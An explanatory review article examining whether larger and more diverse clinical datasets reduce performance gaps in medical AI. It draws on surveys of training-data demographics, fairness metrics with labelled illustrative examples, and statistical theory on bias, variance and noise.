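# Do larger and more diverse clinical datasets make medical AI fairer?

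## The claim that more data would make medical AI fairer

Medical AI models use patterns in the records of earlier patients, called training data, to estimate something about a new patient, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant. Each record has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis code or a radiologist's finding. Researchers measure how well the model works by comparing its predictions with the labels in test data, which are records not used in training. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX was trained on 5,909 patients who entered studies between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019. Van Calster and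 colleagues call such a test external because the patients come from a different time, place or setting. An internal test uses patients from the same population as the training data.

A model that works well on average can still do worse for some patients than for others. *One Size Fits None* (2025) found that performance varied with patient characteristics across several prediction tasks, and it recommends checking every model by subgroup before clinical use. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded attribute, such as sex, race, age band, skin type or insurance. A performance gap is the difference between subgroups on a stated measure.

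Many researchers and policymakers attribute these gaps to missing data. They argue that groups missing from the training data get worse predictions, and that these groups are missing because health records are scarce, kept within institutions or drawn from only a few places. They conclude that larger and more diverse databases would close the gaps.

### The argument and its advocates

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz explained all three steps to general readers in Scientific American's *Health Care AI Systems Are Biased* (2020). For the first step, they cite chest X-ray models that do worse for whichever sex is underrepresented in the training data, and the concern that skin-cancer models, many of which are trained mainly on light-skinned patients, will do worse on darker skin. The reasoning is that training adjusts a model to reduce its errors across all the records it receives, so a subgroup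 with few records has little effect on the result, and the model may not get enough cases to learn how a disease looks different in that subgroup. *Leaving none behind in the digital health era* (Denniston, 2020) compares the problem to a satnav that works brilliantly in London or New York but may get its driver completely lost elsewhere.

Denniston, an ophthalmologist, was also one of the five people who made "health data poverty" a standard term. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Health data poverty*, define it as the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because representative data are scarce. A review of public eye-imaging datasets, *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, had already proposed "a new form of data poverty" in much the same sense. Because the definition includes the cause, it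 excludes a group that a model serves badly for some other reason, such as wrong diagnoses in its records. The 2021 paper is a Viewpoint, an argued opinion, and its definition does not establish how much of any known gap comes from scarcity.

The second step, on why the data are missing, has the most concrete support. The Scientific American essay blames strict privacy laws with severe penalties for mistakes, record systems that cannot exchange files, and public distrust after two decades of technology companies using personal data. Hospitals also have a financial reason not to share data, since a study cited in the essay found that those that did were more likely to lose patients to local competitors. In poorer countries, digital records often do not exist. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, point to the cost of electronic records in sub-Saharan Africa,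 poor internet connections, power cuts, and as many as 2.3 million Filipino families without electricity. Rambabu (2025), in *How can we … address dataset scarcity challenges and mitigate algorithmic bias*, reports further reasons from clinicians at Makerere University in Uganda, including complex ethical approval, fear that others will misuse or exploit the data, and public mistrust of researchers.

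Seastedt and colleagues want more data sharing even at some risk to privacy. To gauge that risk, they collected 186 US news stories from five years about re-identification, the tracing of an anonymous record back to a named person. Of these, 143 discussed it in theory, 20 covered research and 23 described an actual case, none involving health data. This is somewhat reassuring, but journalists can only report the re-identifications that come to light. Seastedt and colleagues also argue that tighter rules would hurt poor countries most, because they would be less able to afford joining international databases, though they admit that no data directly support this yet.

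England has tried this remedy at national scale. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) describes Foresight, a model trained on National Health Service data for 57 million people to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. Foresight's lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, gave the first step of the argument as the reason for using these data: "AI models are only as good as the data on which they're trained." Tomlinson added that national data would represent the minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out. Within weeks the project also became an example of the second step. RCGP (2025), the professional body for family doctors, objected that data meant for Covid-19 research were being used to train an AI model, and NHS England told Pulse, a news outlet for family doctors,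 that it had agreed to pause the project during a review.

Onuh's *AI in healthcare risks could exclude 5 billion people*, published by the World Economic Forum in October 2025, lists building diverse global datasets as the first priority for governments. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, from 2026, repeats the first step of the argument almost as a premise, stating that performance drops sharply for minority populations because they are scarce in real data.

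The more careful advocates acknowledge the limits of diverse data. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz concede that it does not guarantee an end to bias, and mention the narrow range of people who build and fund the tools. Seastedt and colleagues warn that badly collected data from poorer countries could do harm. They also describe a breast-cancer model that reflected patients' ethnicity instead of tumour biology, because hospitals stained their tissue samples differently and one hospital had more Black patients than many of the others. In *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026), researchers at the Indian Council of Medical Research and partner institutes also worry about skewed datasets, but they object to treating the problem as only a shortage of data. They argue that it also matters who controls the data, and propose a data commons run by institutions in the global South.

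People who repeat the claim often leave out that caution. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a December 2025 survey of 941 academic physicians, mentions a well-known algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted health-care costs instead of illness. It then notes that such bias persists in other kinds of models and attributes this largely to a lack of diversity in the datasets.

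### Size and diversity

The phrase "large and diverse data" combines two properties that do not always occur together. PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, comes from one Spanish hospital and two scanners. The first image set to earn a gold grade in India's MIDAS programme contains only 1,000 pictures of oral lesions, but they come from six cancer centres.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 patients, of whom 5,000 belong to a subgroup that makes up 15% of the patients the model will serve. The subgroup is underrepresented because its share of the training data is only 5%. If the same hospitals keep collecting data until the database has tripled, it will hold 15,000 patients from the subgroup, but their share will still be 5%. Replacing 10,000 of the original majority patients with 10,000 from the subgroup would also bring the count to 15,000, but it would raise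 the share to 15% without enlarging the database. Anyone who claims that more data will help therefore has to say whether the improvement would come from the subgroup's count or its share.

Adding more data tends to preserve a dataset's skew, because records accumulate where people use health care. According to *An introduction to digital determinants of health*, most of the data in pooled datasets come from people with more access to services, and people who do not use those services are missing. *Big Data in Context* reports that Hispanic and Latino people made up 7% of participants across 51 US biobanks, compared with 18% of the population. The same article distinguishes "data absenteeism", which is absence from the data, from "chauvinism", which is blind faith in large but messy and incomplete records of poorer people. Greater volume does not fix the second problem. Foresight has a different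 weakness. Its data cover a whole population, so underrepresentation should be slight, but Richard Dobson, one of its leaders, called them "broad but shallow" because they lack clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans.

"Diversity" can mean several things. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) cite a taxonomy with five meanings: variety in the content, the places of collection, the type of data, the demographics of the people included, and the backgrounds of those who wrote the labels. A hospital chain can add data from ten more sites, and so increase diversity in the second sense, without making its patients any more varied. Sourget and colleagues also caution that data from extra hospitals may make a model perform worse. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the patients or records a model learned from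 and those it is used on.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk, and a hospital flags everyone with an estimate of 30% or above. This cut-off is a shared threshold because it is the same for all subgroups. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 36 |
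| Patients without the condition | 800 | 140 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 14 |
| Cases the model expects (the sum of its risks) | 200 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. It is 80% in group A (160 out of 200) and 60% in group B (36 out of 60), a gap of 20 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. It is 10% in both groups (80 out of 800 in group A and 14 out of 140 in group B).

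Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate, checked within each subgroup. For group A, the model predicts 200 cases and 200 occur. For group B, it predicts 40 and 60 occur, so its average predicted risk is 20% when the observed rate is 30%. Van Calster and colleagues treat this comparison of averages as the simplest of four levels of calibration. Stricter checks test whether, for instance, about a third of patients with a predicted risk of 33% turn out to be ill.

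So the model treats the two groups equally by one measure and unequally by two others, and calling it "fair" means little without specifying the measure. Averages also hide the disparity. Across both groups, the model finds 196 of 260 ill patients, or 75%, which is much closer to the rate for group A than for group B.

The AUROC, the figure that studies of medical AI most often report, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that cannot tell the two apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Van Calster and colleagues show how much this leaves out. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would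 be advised against advanced surgery. The same can happen within a subgroup. If a model halved the predicted risk of every patient in group B, the AUROC within that group would not change, but its sensitivity at a shared threshold could fall a long way.

Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. For ADNEX, doctors often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The sensitivities, and possibly the gap between them, would change with the threshold.

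### How a gap can close

The gap in sensitivity closes if group B's rises from 60% to 80%, so that the model finds 48 of its 60 ill patients instead of 36. It also closes if group A's falls from 80% to 60%, but then the model misses 40 more ill patients and nobody in group B is better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this second route levelling down and argue that many standard methods for making models fair work at least partly this way, because they aim only at equality between groups. Even raising group B's sensitivity usually has a drawback, since a lower threshold for group B would find more of its ill patients but also flag more of its healthy ones.

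Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, use coin tosses to show that the gap between two groups can shrink while the model gets worse for both. If coin tosses replace a random half of the model's decisions, sensitivity falls to 65% in group A and 55% in group B. This halves the gap, but the false positive rate in both groups rises from 10% to 30%. If coin tosses replace every decision, the gap disappears, but the model is useless. They therefore ask researchers to report performance for both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, along with the gap.

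More data can also widen the gap between groups while helping the worse-off group. Suppose a larger database raises a model's sensitivity to 90% for group A and 65% for group B. The gap grows from 20 points to 25, but the model finds three more of group B's ill patients. Whether this is fairer depends on whether fairness means a smaller gap between the groups or better results for the worse-off group, and advocates of more data seldom say which they mean.

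### Rival explanations

Missing data are only one possible cause of a performance gap. Labels may be wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one subgroup. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) links the effect of these errors on performance to the subgroup's size and to how easily a model can distinguish its members from other patients. A model may also rely on proxy features, which reveal subgroup membership indirectly, instead of signs of the disease. The hospitals that supply the data may differ from those that use the model in equipment, how common a disease is or how late patients seek help. A single threshold may work for one subgroup but not for another whose risk scores are too low or too high.

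## Surveys of whose records medical AI learns from

Missing data is the easiest of these explanations to check, because researchers can compare the patients in a training set with the patients a model will serve. Surveys have compared the two groups by place, skin type, age, sex and race. They mostly support the premise that training data are unrepresentative, although many studies disclose too little about their patients for anyone to tell.

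### Where the patients live

The best-known survey is *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) by Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, the three Stanford researchers who wrote the Scientific American essay. They counted the US states that supply patients for deep learning, the technique behind most models that read medical images. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for articles published from 2015 to 2019. A study qualified if it trained an image-reading model on at least one group of US patients and compared the model with doctors or tested the two together. Of the 74 studies that qualified, 35 were in radiology, 16 in ophthalmology, 11 in dermatology, eight in pathology, and two each in gastroenterology and cardiology, according to Ridley's *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*. The researchers assigned each hospital's patients to the hospital's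 home state unless the paper said otherwise, and when a paper was unclear, they wrote to its authors.

Of the 74 studies, 56 had at least one group of patients who could be traced to a particular state. Forty of those 56 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while Pennsylvania came next with five. Thirty-four states supplied no identifiable group. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), about 60% of the studies relied on California, Massachusetts and New York alone. Only about a fifth of Americans live in those three states.

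The survey counted studies, though, not patients, so a study with 200 images had the same weight as one with 200,000. The other 18 studies used national trials, research consortia or sources that the researchers could not place, and some of their patients may well have come from the 34 "missing" states. Including those 18 in the total lowers the share of studies known to have used the three states to 54%. Later accounts have tended to make the result sound stronger. In their own policy brief, the researchers wrote that the "vast majority" of health data used to build AI comes from three states. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) cites the survey for a range of 70–90% that does not appear in the survey.

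Adding patients from states with little or no data could also make the datasets less racially diverse. California has far more Hispanic and Asian residents than most states, and a hospital in Maine would add mostly White patients.

Kaushal attributed the pattern to the fact that many people who build medical AI work at prestigious coastal teaching hospitals and use the records they can reach, which come from "the Stanfords and UCSFs and Mass Generals" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Bulk of clinical AI systems’ data comes from just 3 states*). Free public datasets can lead researchers elsewhere to rely on records from the same kind of hospital. MIMIC-IV, one of the most widely used collections of hospital records, comes entirely from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which built a test for AI assistants from these records,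 warns that its results may not carry over to community hospitals or other countries.

Medical datasets are also unevenly distributed across countries. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) cites reviews finding that more than half of the datasets used for clinical AI came from the United States or China, and that no public clinical text dataset of known origin came from Africa or Oceania. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) traced about 75% of public abdominal CT datasets to the United States, Canada and Europe. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- or middle-income countries.

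Studies of models closer to routine use show the same pattern. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in March 2026, examined 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Among the 164 studies that gave a location, 95.1% of the patient groups came from high- or upper-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. These figures describe the patients in studies of finished models, not the training data. This research therefore could not have detected a failure in the poorest countries.

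### What a million skin images leave out

Dermatology has the most detailed survey of the people in its images. For *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of 1,135,082 images and compared its makeup with estimates of who sees a dermatologist worldwide. Skin types V and VI, the darkest on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, account for 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of the visits. Children account for 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of the comparison population. Gröger and colleagues attribute the shortage of children partly to stricter consent and privacy rules, and partly to the many archives that concentrate on skin cancer, which mostly affects adults.

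The 5.8% is largely an AI estimate. Hardly any images came with a recorded skin type, so Gröger and colleagues trained a model to infer it, which raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points. To check the model, they compared its estimates on 150 cases with those of five dermatologists, who agreed with the model more than they agreed with one another. Their agreement with the model makes the broad imbalance believable, but their disagreement with one another suggests that skin type is hard to judge from a photograph, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

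Gröger and colleagues also tested whether newer images differ from older ones. Their software places similar images close together on a map. For each year, they measured how far the new images lay from older ones and compared this with the distance expected for a random sample of the older images. By this measure, novelty has levelled off near the random baseline, even though the datasets gained more than a million images between 2017 and 2025. The main exception was 2024, when a large set of images from whole-body photography was added. Distance on the map depends on what the software treats as similar, however, and an image that looks redundant there might still help a model. The number of diseases shown on fair skin kept growing, but on the darkest skin it stayed close to zero.

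Public chest X-ray collections differ widely in the age and sex of their patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared three of them, using only images taken from back to front. Women made up 34.4% of the patients in CheXpert, 45.4% in ChestX-ray14 and 52.9% in PadChest, the Spanish collection. Ages differed even more, with 11.9% of patients over 65 in ChestX-ray14 and 62.6% in PadChest. Whether a collection is representative depends on the patients a clinic treats, so either of these could be unsuitable for a particular clinic. A fourth collection, MIMIC-CXR, had no age or sex data available for the comparison.

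In Alzheimer's datasets, a subgroup can make up a relatively high share of participants and still include few people. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets*, from July 2026, examined 24 public datasets. Twelve reported ethnicity, and White participants often made up more than 80% of those datasets. WRAP had the highest share of Black participants at 18.8%, which is above the Black share of the US population. But that is only 287 of 1,526 participants, so any analysis that splits them by age, sex or stage of disease will soon have too few cases.

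### What studies do not report

Many studies do not describe their patients well enough for this kind of check. Otokiti and colleagues reviewed about 390 studies of models meant to inform patient care and found that 84% did not report the race of the patients in the training data, and 31% did not report their gender. Among US studies, 56% reported race and 77% reported gender. The counts in the review's table imply that only about 7% of studies from other countries reported race. Part of that difference may be because many countries do not routinely include race in medical records.

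The newest large survey, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the total) also gave the product's performance for the same subgroups. Race or ethnicity was reported least often, with 45 studies (8%) giving patient numbers and eight of those also giving performance. The survey examined test data and did not cover manufacturers' training data. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-sponsored studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

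Walston and colleagues use a short calculation to show how much an average can hide. Suppose 100 patients have a condition, 47 of them are women, and a product finds 84 of the 100. If all 16 missed patients are women, the product has found 31 of 47 women, a sensitivity of 66%. In general:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ subgroup's share of the patients with the condition

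Where studies reported race, Asian patients typically had a share of 14%. For a subgroup of that size, the lowest possible figure is zero, because the product could miss all 14 and still find 84 of the 100. Nobody expects a real product to fail this badly, but for small groups this lower limit is so loose that a good overall result gives almost no assurance that the product works for them.

Reporting results by subgroup would not always show whether a model is fair, because a dataset may have too few patients for a reliable comparison. Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients of each sex a study of tuberculosis detection would need, and found that 14 of 21 datasets probably had too few.

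*Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, published in September 2026, found that 96 of 268 studies from mid-2020 to mid-2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The yearly share did not improve steadily, going from 46% to 24%, then to 44% and 35%. Such reporting is even rarer in regulators' public files. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a finding that only 3.6% of the files on AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclose race or ethnicity. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* describes the same lack of disclosure for dementia devices.

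Surveys of demographic makeup describe only the minority of datasets whose owners chose to publish demographic details, and those datasets may be more or less skewed than the rest. A dataset without these details is not necessarily skewed.

### How patients come to be in a database

Barriers to care keep many people out of medical databases. *Voice EHR*, a 2025 paper on recording health information by voice, lists gaps in insurance, transport problems and a lack of local clinics among the reasons electronic records underrepresent some groups. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes people who die before a hospital can record them. In the United States, Black patients whose hearts stop outside hospital are less likely to receive resuscitation and to reach a hospital. A model trained on hospital records to predict survival does not learn from those who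 died at home.

Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to discharge themselves from intensive care against medical advice, and people who do so have a death rate almost 50% higher over the next eight years. El Mir and colleagues argue that models will underestimate how ill these patients are because their records end before their worst outcomes occur.

People who stay may still have thinner records. Patients from marginalised groups more often receive care from several institutions, each of which holds only part of their record. In an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, which El Mir and colleagues cite, staff measured the blood sugar of English speakers 8% more often than that of other patients. But the same analysis found 6% more measurements for Black patients and 11% more for Hispanic patients than for White patients, even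 after adjusting for how ill they were. A developer who assumed that disadvantaged patients always have fewer entries would have made the wrong correction here. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the extra tests may reflect doctors' worries about these patients, in which case a model could wrongly treat those worries as signs of illness.

The hospital also affects how much a record contains. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of models trained on health records, used 292,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and 4.0 million from Columbia University's medical centre in New York for training. Columbia supplied almost 14 times as many patients but fewer than three times as many recorded events. Its records averaged about 390 events per patient, compared with almost 2,000 in MIMIC-IV, where the records come from hospital stays. *FoMoH* also found that a Stanford dataset of fewer than 7,000 patients had denser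 records than Columbia's for every type of data it measured. The number of patients is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from each one.

Requiring consent tends to skew a database further, toward people who have time, good health and some trust in the institution that asks them. When records are included automatically unless a patient objects, far fewer people are missing, but distrust can still make patients in some communities more likely to opt out.

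### Four large databases

The largest resources differ in which of these filters they apply. UK Biobank closed to new members in 2010, so its size is fixed. The other sizes below are from 2025.

| Resource | Size | How people enter | Main known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | About 500,000 | They accepted a postal invitation at ages 40 to 69 | Younger adults; people in poor health or deprived areas |
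| All of Us (US) | More than 633,000 with data available | They volunteer, and the programme seeks out groups that research has neglected | People who do not volunteer; many members lack linked medical records |
| Cosmos (mainly US) | About 300 million | Their hospital or clinic uses Epic's software and contributes records | People with little or no care; hospitals that use other software |
| NHS records behind Foresight (England) | About 57 million | They use the National Health Service | People who opt out or rarely seek care; clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans |

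UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people who lived near its assessment centres, and around 5.5% joined. Fry and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population*, found that members smoked less, had fewer illnesses and lived in less deprived areas than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower for men and 56% lower for women. Inviting another nine million people in the same way would probably have attracted similar volunteers, and a larger sample does not reduce the error caused by selective joining.

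All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, set out to avoid this result by recruiting through community groups and clinics as well as large hospitals. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) reported that 46% of the 245,388 people whose genomes the programme had sequenced belonged to racial and ethnic minorities underrepresented in research. All of Us is roughly the same size as UK Biobank but far more racially diverse, since about 95% of UK Biobank's members are White. But All of Us members are still volunteers. Poor or rural people who join may differ in health and outlook from neighbours who would never join, and racial percentages don't measure that difference.

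Cosmos belongs to Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, and pools the records of health systems that use it. Patients do not have to volunteer, which removes the main weakness of UK Biobank. The gaps in Cosmos come from differences in access to care. An uninsured person who visits an emergency department once in ten years may count as one of its 300 million patients, but the record will contain very little. Models may also use only some of the patients in the database. Waxler and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* on the records of 118 million Cosmos patients.

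The English records come closest to covering everyone, because the NHS is free at the point of use and almost everyone registers with a family doctor. England lets patients opt out of some uses of their records for research and planning, and roughly one in 20 has done so. That loss is small overall but could be serious for a community in which opting out is common. The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, also gives people a right to opt out of research uses, most of which begin in 2029.

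None of the four is the most representative for every purpose. A developer who needs brain scans could not use the records behind Foresight, however complete their coverage. UK Biobank has scans, but the way it selected its members favours healthy people.

### From missing patients to unequal errors

These surveys all compare one list of people with another, and none measures whether a model makes more mistakes for patients missing from its training data. Stanford HAI acknowledged this about the survey of US states, which found no bad outcomes from the models it covered. Altman, one of the survey's three researchers, said the field still had to learn the effect of these biases and "whether considerable investments should be made to remove them".

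A group's absence from the training data may matter more for some tasks than for others. A broken wrist probably looks much the same on an X-ray in Idaho as in California, so a model might work well in Idaho without training on any patients from there. A rash can look very different on dark and light skin, so the shortage of dark-skinned patients is more worrying. To find out whether a group's absence causes the errors, researchers have to change its share of the training data, keep everything else the same, and measure the model's mistakes.

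## Theory of which errors more data can remove

Statistical theory divides a model's error into parts with different remedies, and only one of them reliably shrinks as the number of patients grows. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) applies this division to differences in error between groups.

### Bias, variance and noise

Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training data. If a hospital trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same number of patients, the resulting models would make different predictions for some patients. Variance tends to be largest for groups with few patients, especially if the model is flexible enough to fit those patients' individual peculiarities.

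Statistical bias is the difference between the average prediction of models trained on different samples of patients and the best prediction that the same inputs allow. For example, very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a model that assumes a straight-line relationship between blood pressure and risk will be wrong at one end or the other, however many patients it is trained on. This error harms one group more than another if more of its members have blood pressure at that end.

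Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. If 30% of patients with identical records die, the best yes-or-no prediction is that each will survive, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Noise is higher in a group whose records leave out more of what determines the outcome.

In each group, the three parts add up to the total error:

error = noise + bias + variance

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need some adjustment. For instance, variance reduces the error where the typical model is wrong, because a model that disagrees with it is right. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can cancel out, so a model with no gap may still have a fixable problem in each group.

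Adding patients reduces variance, particularly if they come from the group that has few. Reducing bias requires a different model, usually a more flexible one, and reducing noise requires better inputs, such as a laboratory result that the records lacked. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can reliably close the gap using the same inputs unless it gives up some accuracy. That would usually mean levelling down, or making predictions worse for the group that had better ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes groups for which a model does worse than it could from groups whose outcomes are harder to predict.

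### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database MIMIC-IV. Their model used the notes staff wrote during a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. It was a simple logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, with an AUROC of 0.81.

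White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error, as they should have if scarcity were the main cause of the gaps. The lowest error was for the 832 Hispanic patients, and the highest was for the 3,761 patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Death rates probably explain part of this. Only 10.3% of Hispanic patients died, compared with 18.4% of the "Other" group, and a model can get a rare outcome right most of the time by predicting that it won't happen. But the error for Black patients was very different from the error for Hispanic patients, even though their death rate was almost the same, at 10.9%.

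The researchers then trained the model on larger and larger samples, repeating the process 50 times. The error fell in every group before levelling off, and some of the gaps between groups shrank. They also sorted the notes by topic to find which patients had the largest gaps. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for the "Other" group. More training data did not appear to help here, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

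That advice is reasonable, but the evidence is fairly weak. The whole dataset contained only 583 Asian patients, so the error for Asian patients with cancer was estimated from very few people. A levelled-off curve also doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from noise or bias. The model counted words and ignored their order, so a better model might have predicted more accurately from the same notes.

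### A group's own patients and everyone else's

A model trained on everyone can also learn about one group from the others. When Chen and colleagues tried training a separate model for each group, the error rose for both groups, because each model had fewer patients to learn from. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, included this effect in a formula for a group's error:

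group's error ≈ a ÷ (group's patients)^p + b ÷ (all patients)^q + floor

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each count matters, and *p* and *q* set how quickly the error falls as the counts grow. The floor is the noise and bias that would remain with unlimited patients. For example, blood pressure might rise with age at the same rate in two groups but be higher on average in one. Patients from both groups help a model estimate the effect of age, but only a group's own patients help it estimate that group's average. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, *a* is zero and patients from both groups are equally useful.

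If *a* and *p* are the same for every group, the formula implies that the training set with the lowest average error across the whole population overrepresents small groups. This is because an extra patient from a small group reduces that group's error by more than an extra majority patient reduces the majority's. The subgroup in the earlier example makes up 15% of the patients a model will serve, but if error falls with the square root of the number of patients, its best share of the training data is about 24%. So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy has a reason to recruit more patients from small groups.

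Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to photographs of skin lesions, splitting the patients at age 55. The error for older patients depended almost entirely on the number of older patients, while the error for younger patients also fell as the total number of patients grew. For older patients *p* was only 0.20, which implies that halving the part of their error that depends on their number would take 32 times as many older patients.

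Rolf and colleagues warn against taking such numbers literally, because quite different values can fit the same data. When they used each of ten small pilot samples of book reviews to plan a dataset eight times as large, the recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost zero to 82%.

The formula also assumes that adding patients never makes a model worse. In the skin data, the largest source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that source out raised the AUROC on the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) reports that combining data from different hospitals can also reduce accuracy.

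*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why training on a group's own patients matters in some tasks and not in others. An image model converts each picture into a list of numbers before making a prediction. If patients with the same diagnosis get similar numbers whichever group they belong to, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. Alloula and colleagues proved that the mix of groups in the training data can then make little difference to each group's accuracy, at least when developers retrain only the last layer of the model.

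Other tests changed the mix of patient groups or image sources but kept the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its final round of training included any. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when that round left the source out. Both models had already seen a random sample of all groups in an earlier round, so these tests may understate the harm of leaving a group out of training entirely. However, how scarce a group was in the earlier round did not consistently predict whether a larger share later would help it.

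### A worked example of a floor

Suppose a group's error is its floor plus 1/√n, where n is the number of its own patients in the training data. This ignores any benefit from other groups' data, but the square root is realistic. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted curves of this kind to many datasets and found a median exponent of 0.495, close to the square root's 0.5. The median varied by type of model, from 0.325 for random forests to 0.83 for linear classifiers.

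Group A has a floor of 0.10 and 10,000 patients, so its error is 0.10 + 1/100 = 0.11. The table shows what happens as group B grows, first with the same floor as group A and then with a higher one.

| Group B's floor | Group B's patients | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| 0.16 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
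| 0.16 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.185 | 0.075 |
| 0.16 | Unlimited, as in A | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

If both groups have the same error floor (the error that would remain with unlimited data), the whole gap between them comes from having too few patients from group B, and adding 1,200 more removes over half of it. If group B's floor is 0.16, the same 1,200 patients reduce its error by the same amount, but most of the gap remains. Even with unlimited patients in both groups, the gap would be 0.06, and closing it would take better inputs or a different model.

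Each further reduction in error also requires more additional patients than the last. Adding the first 1,200 patients lowers group B's error by 0.025, and adding the next 4,800 lowers it by only half as much.

The effect of more data also depends on which patients are added. Suppose the floors are equal and the hospital quadruples its database without changing the mix. This requires 31,200 more patients and reduces the gap from 0.04 to 0.02. Recruiting 1,200 more patients, all from group B, would instead reduce the gap to 0.015. However, the larger expansion also lowers group A's error, from 0.11 to 0.105.

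More data can even widen the gap in error between two groups. Suppose the small group has the easier task, with 400 patients and an error floor of 0.10, and the large group has 10,000 patients and a floor of 0.16. Their errors are 0.15 and 0.17, a gap of 0.02. As both groups grow, both errors fall towards their floors, but the gap rises towards 0.06 because the small group, which already had the lower error, improves more.

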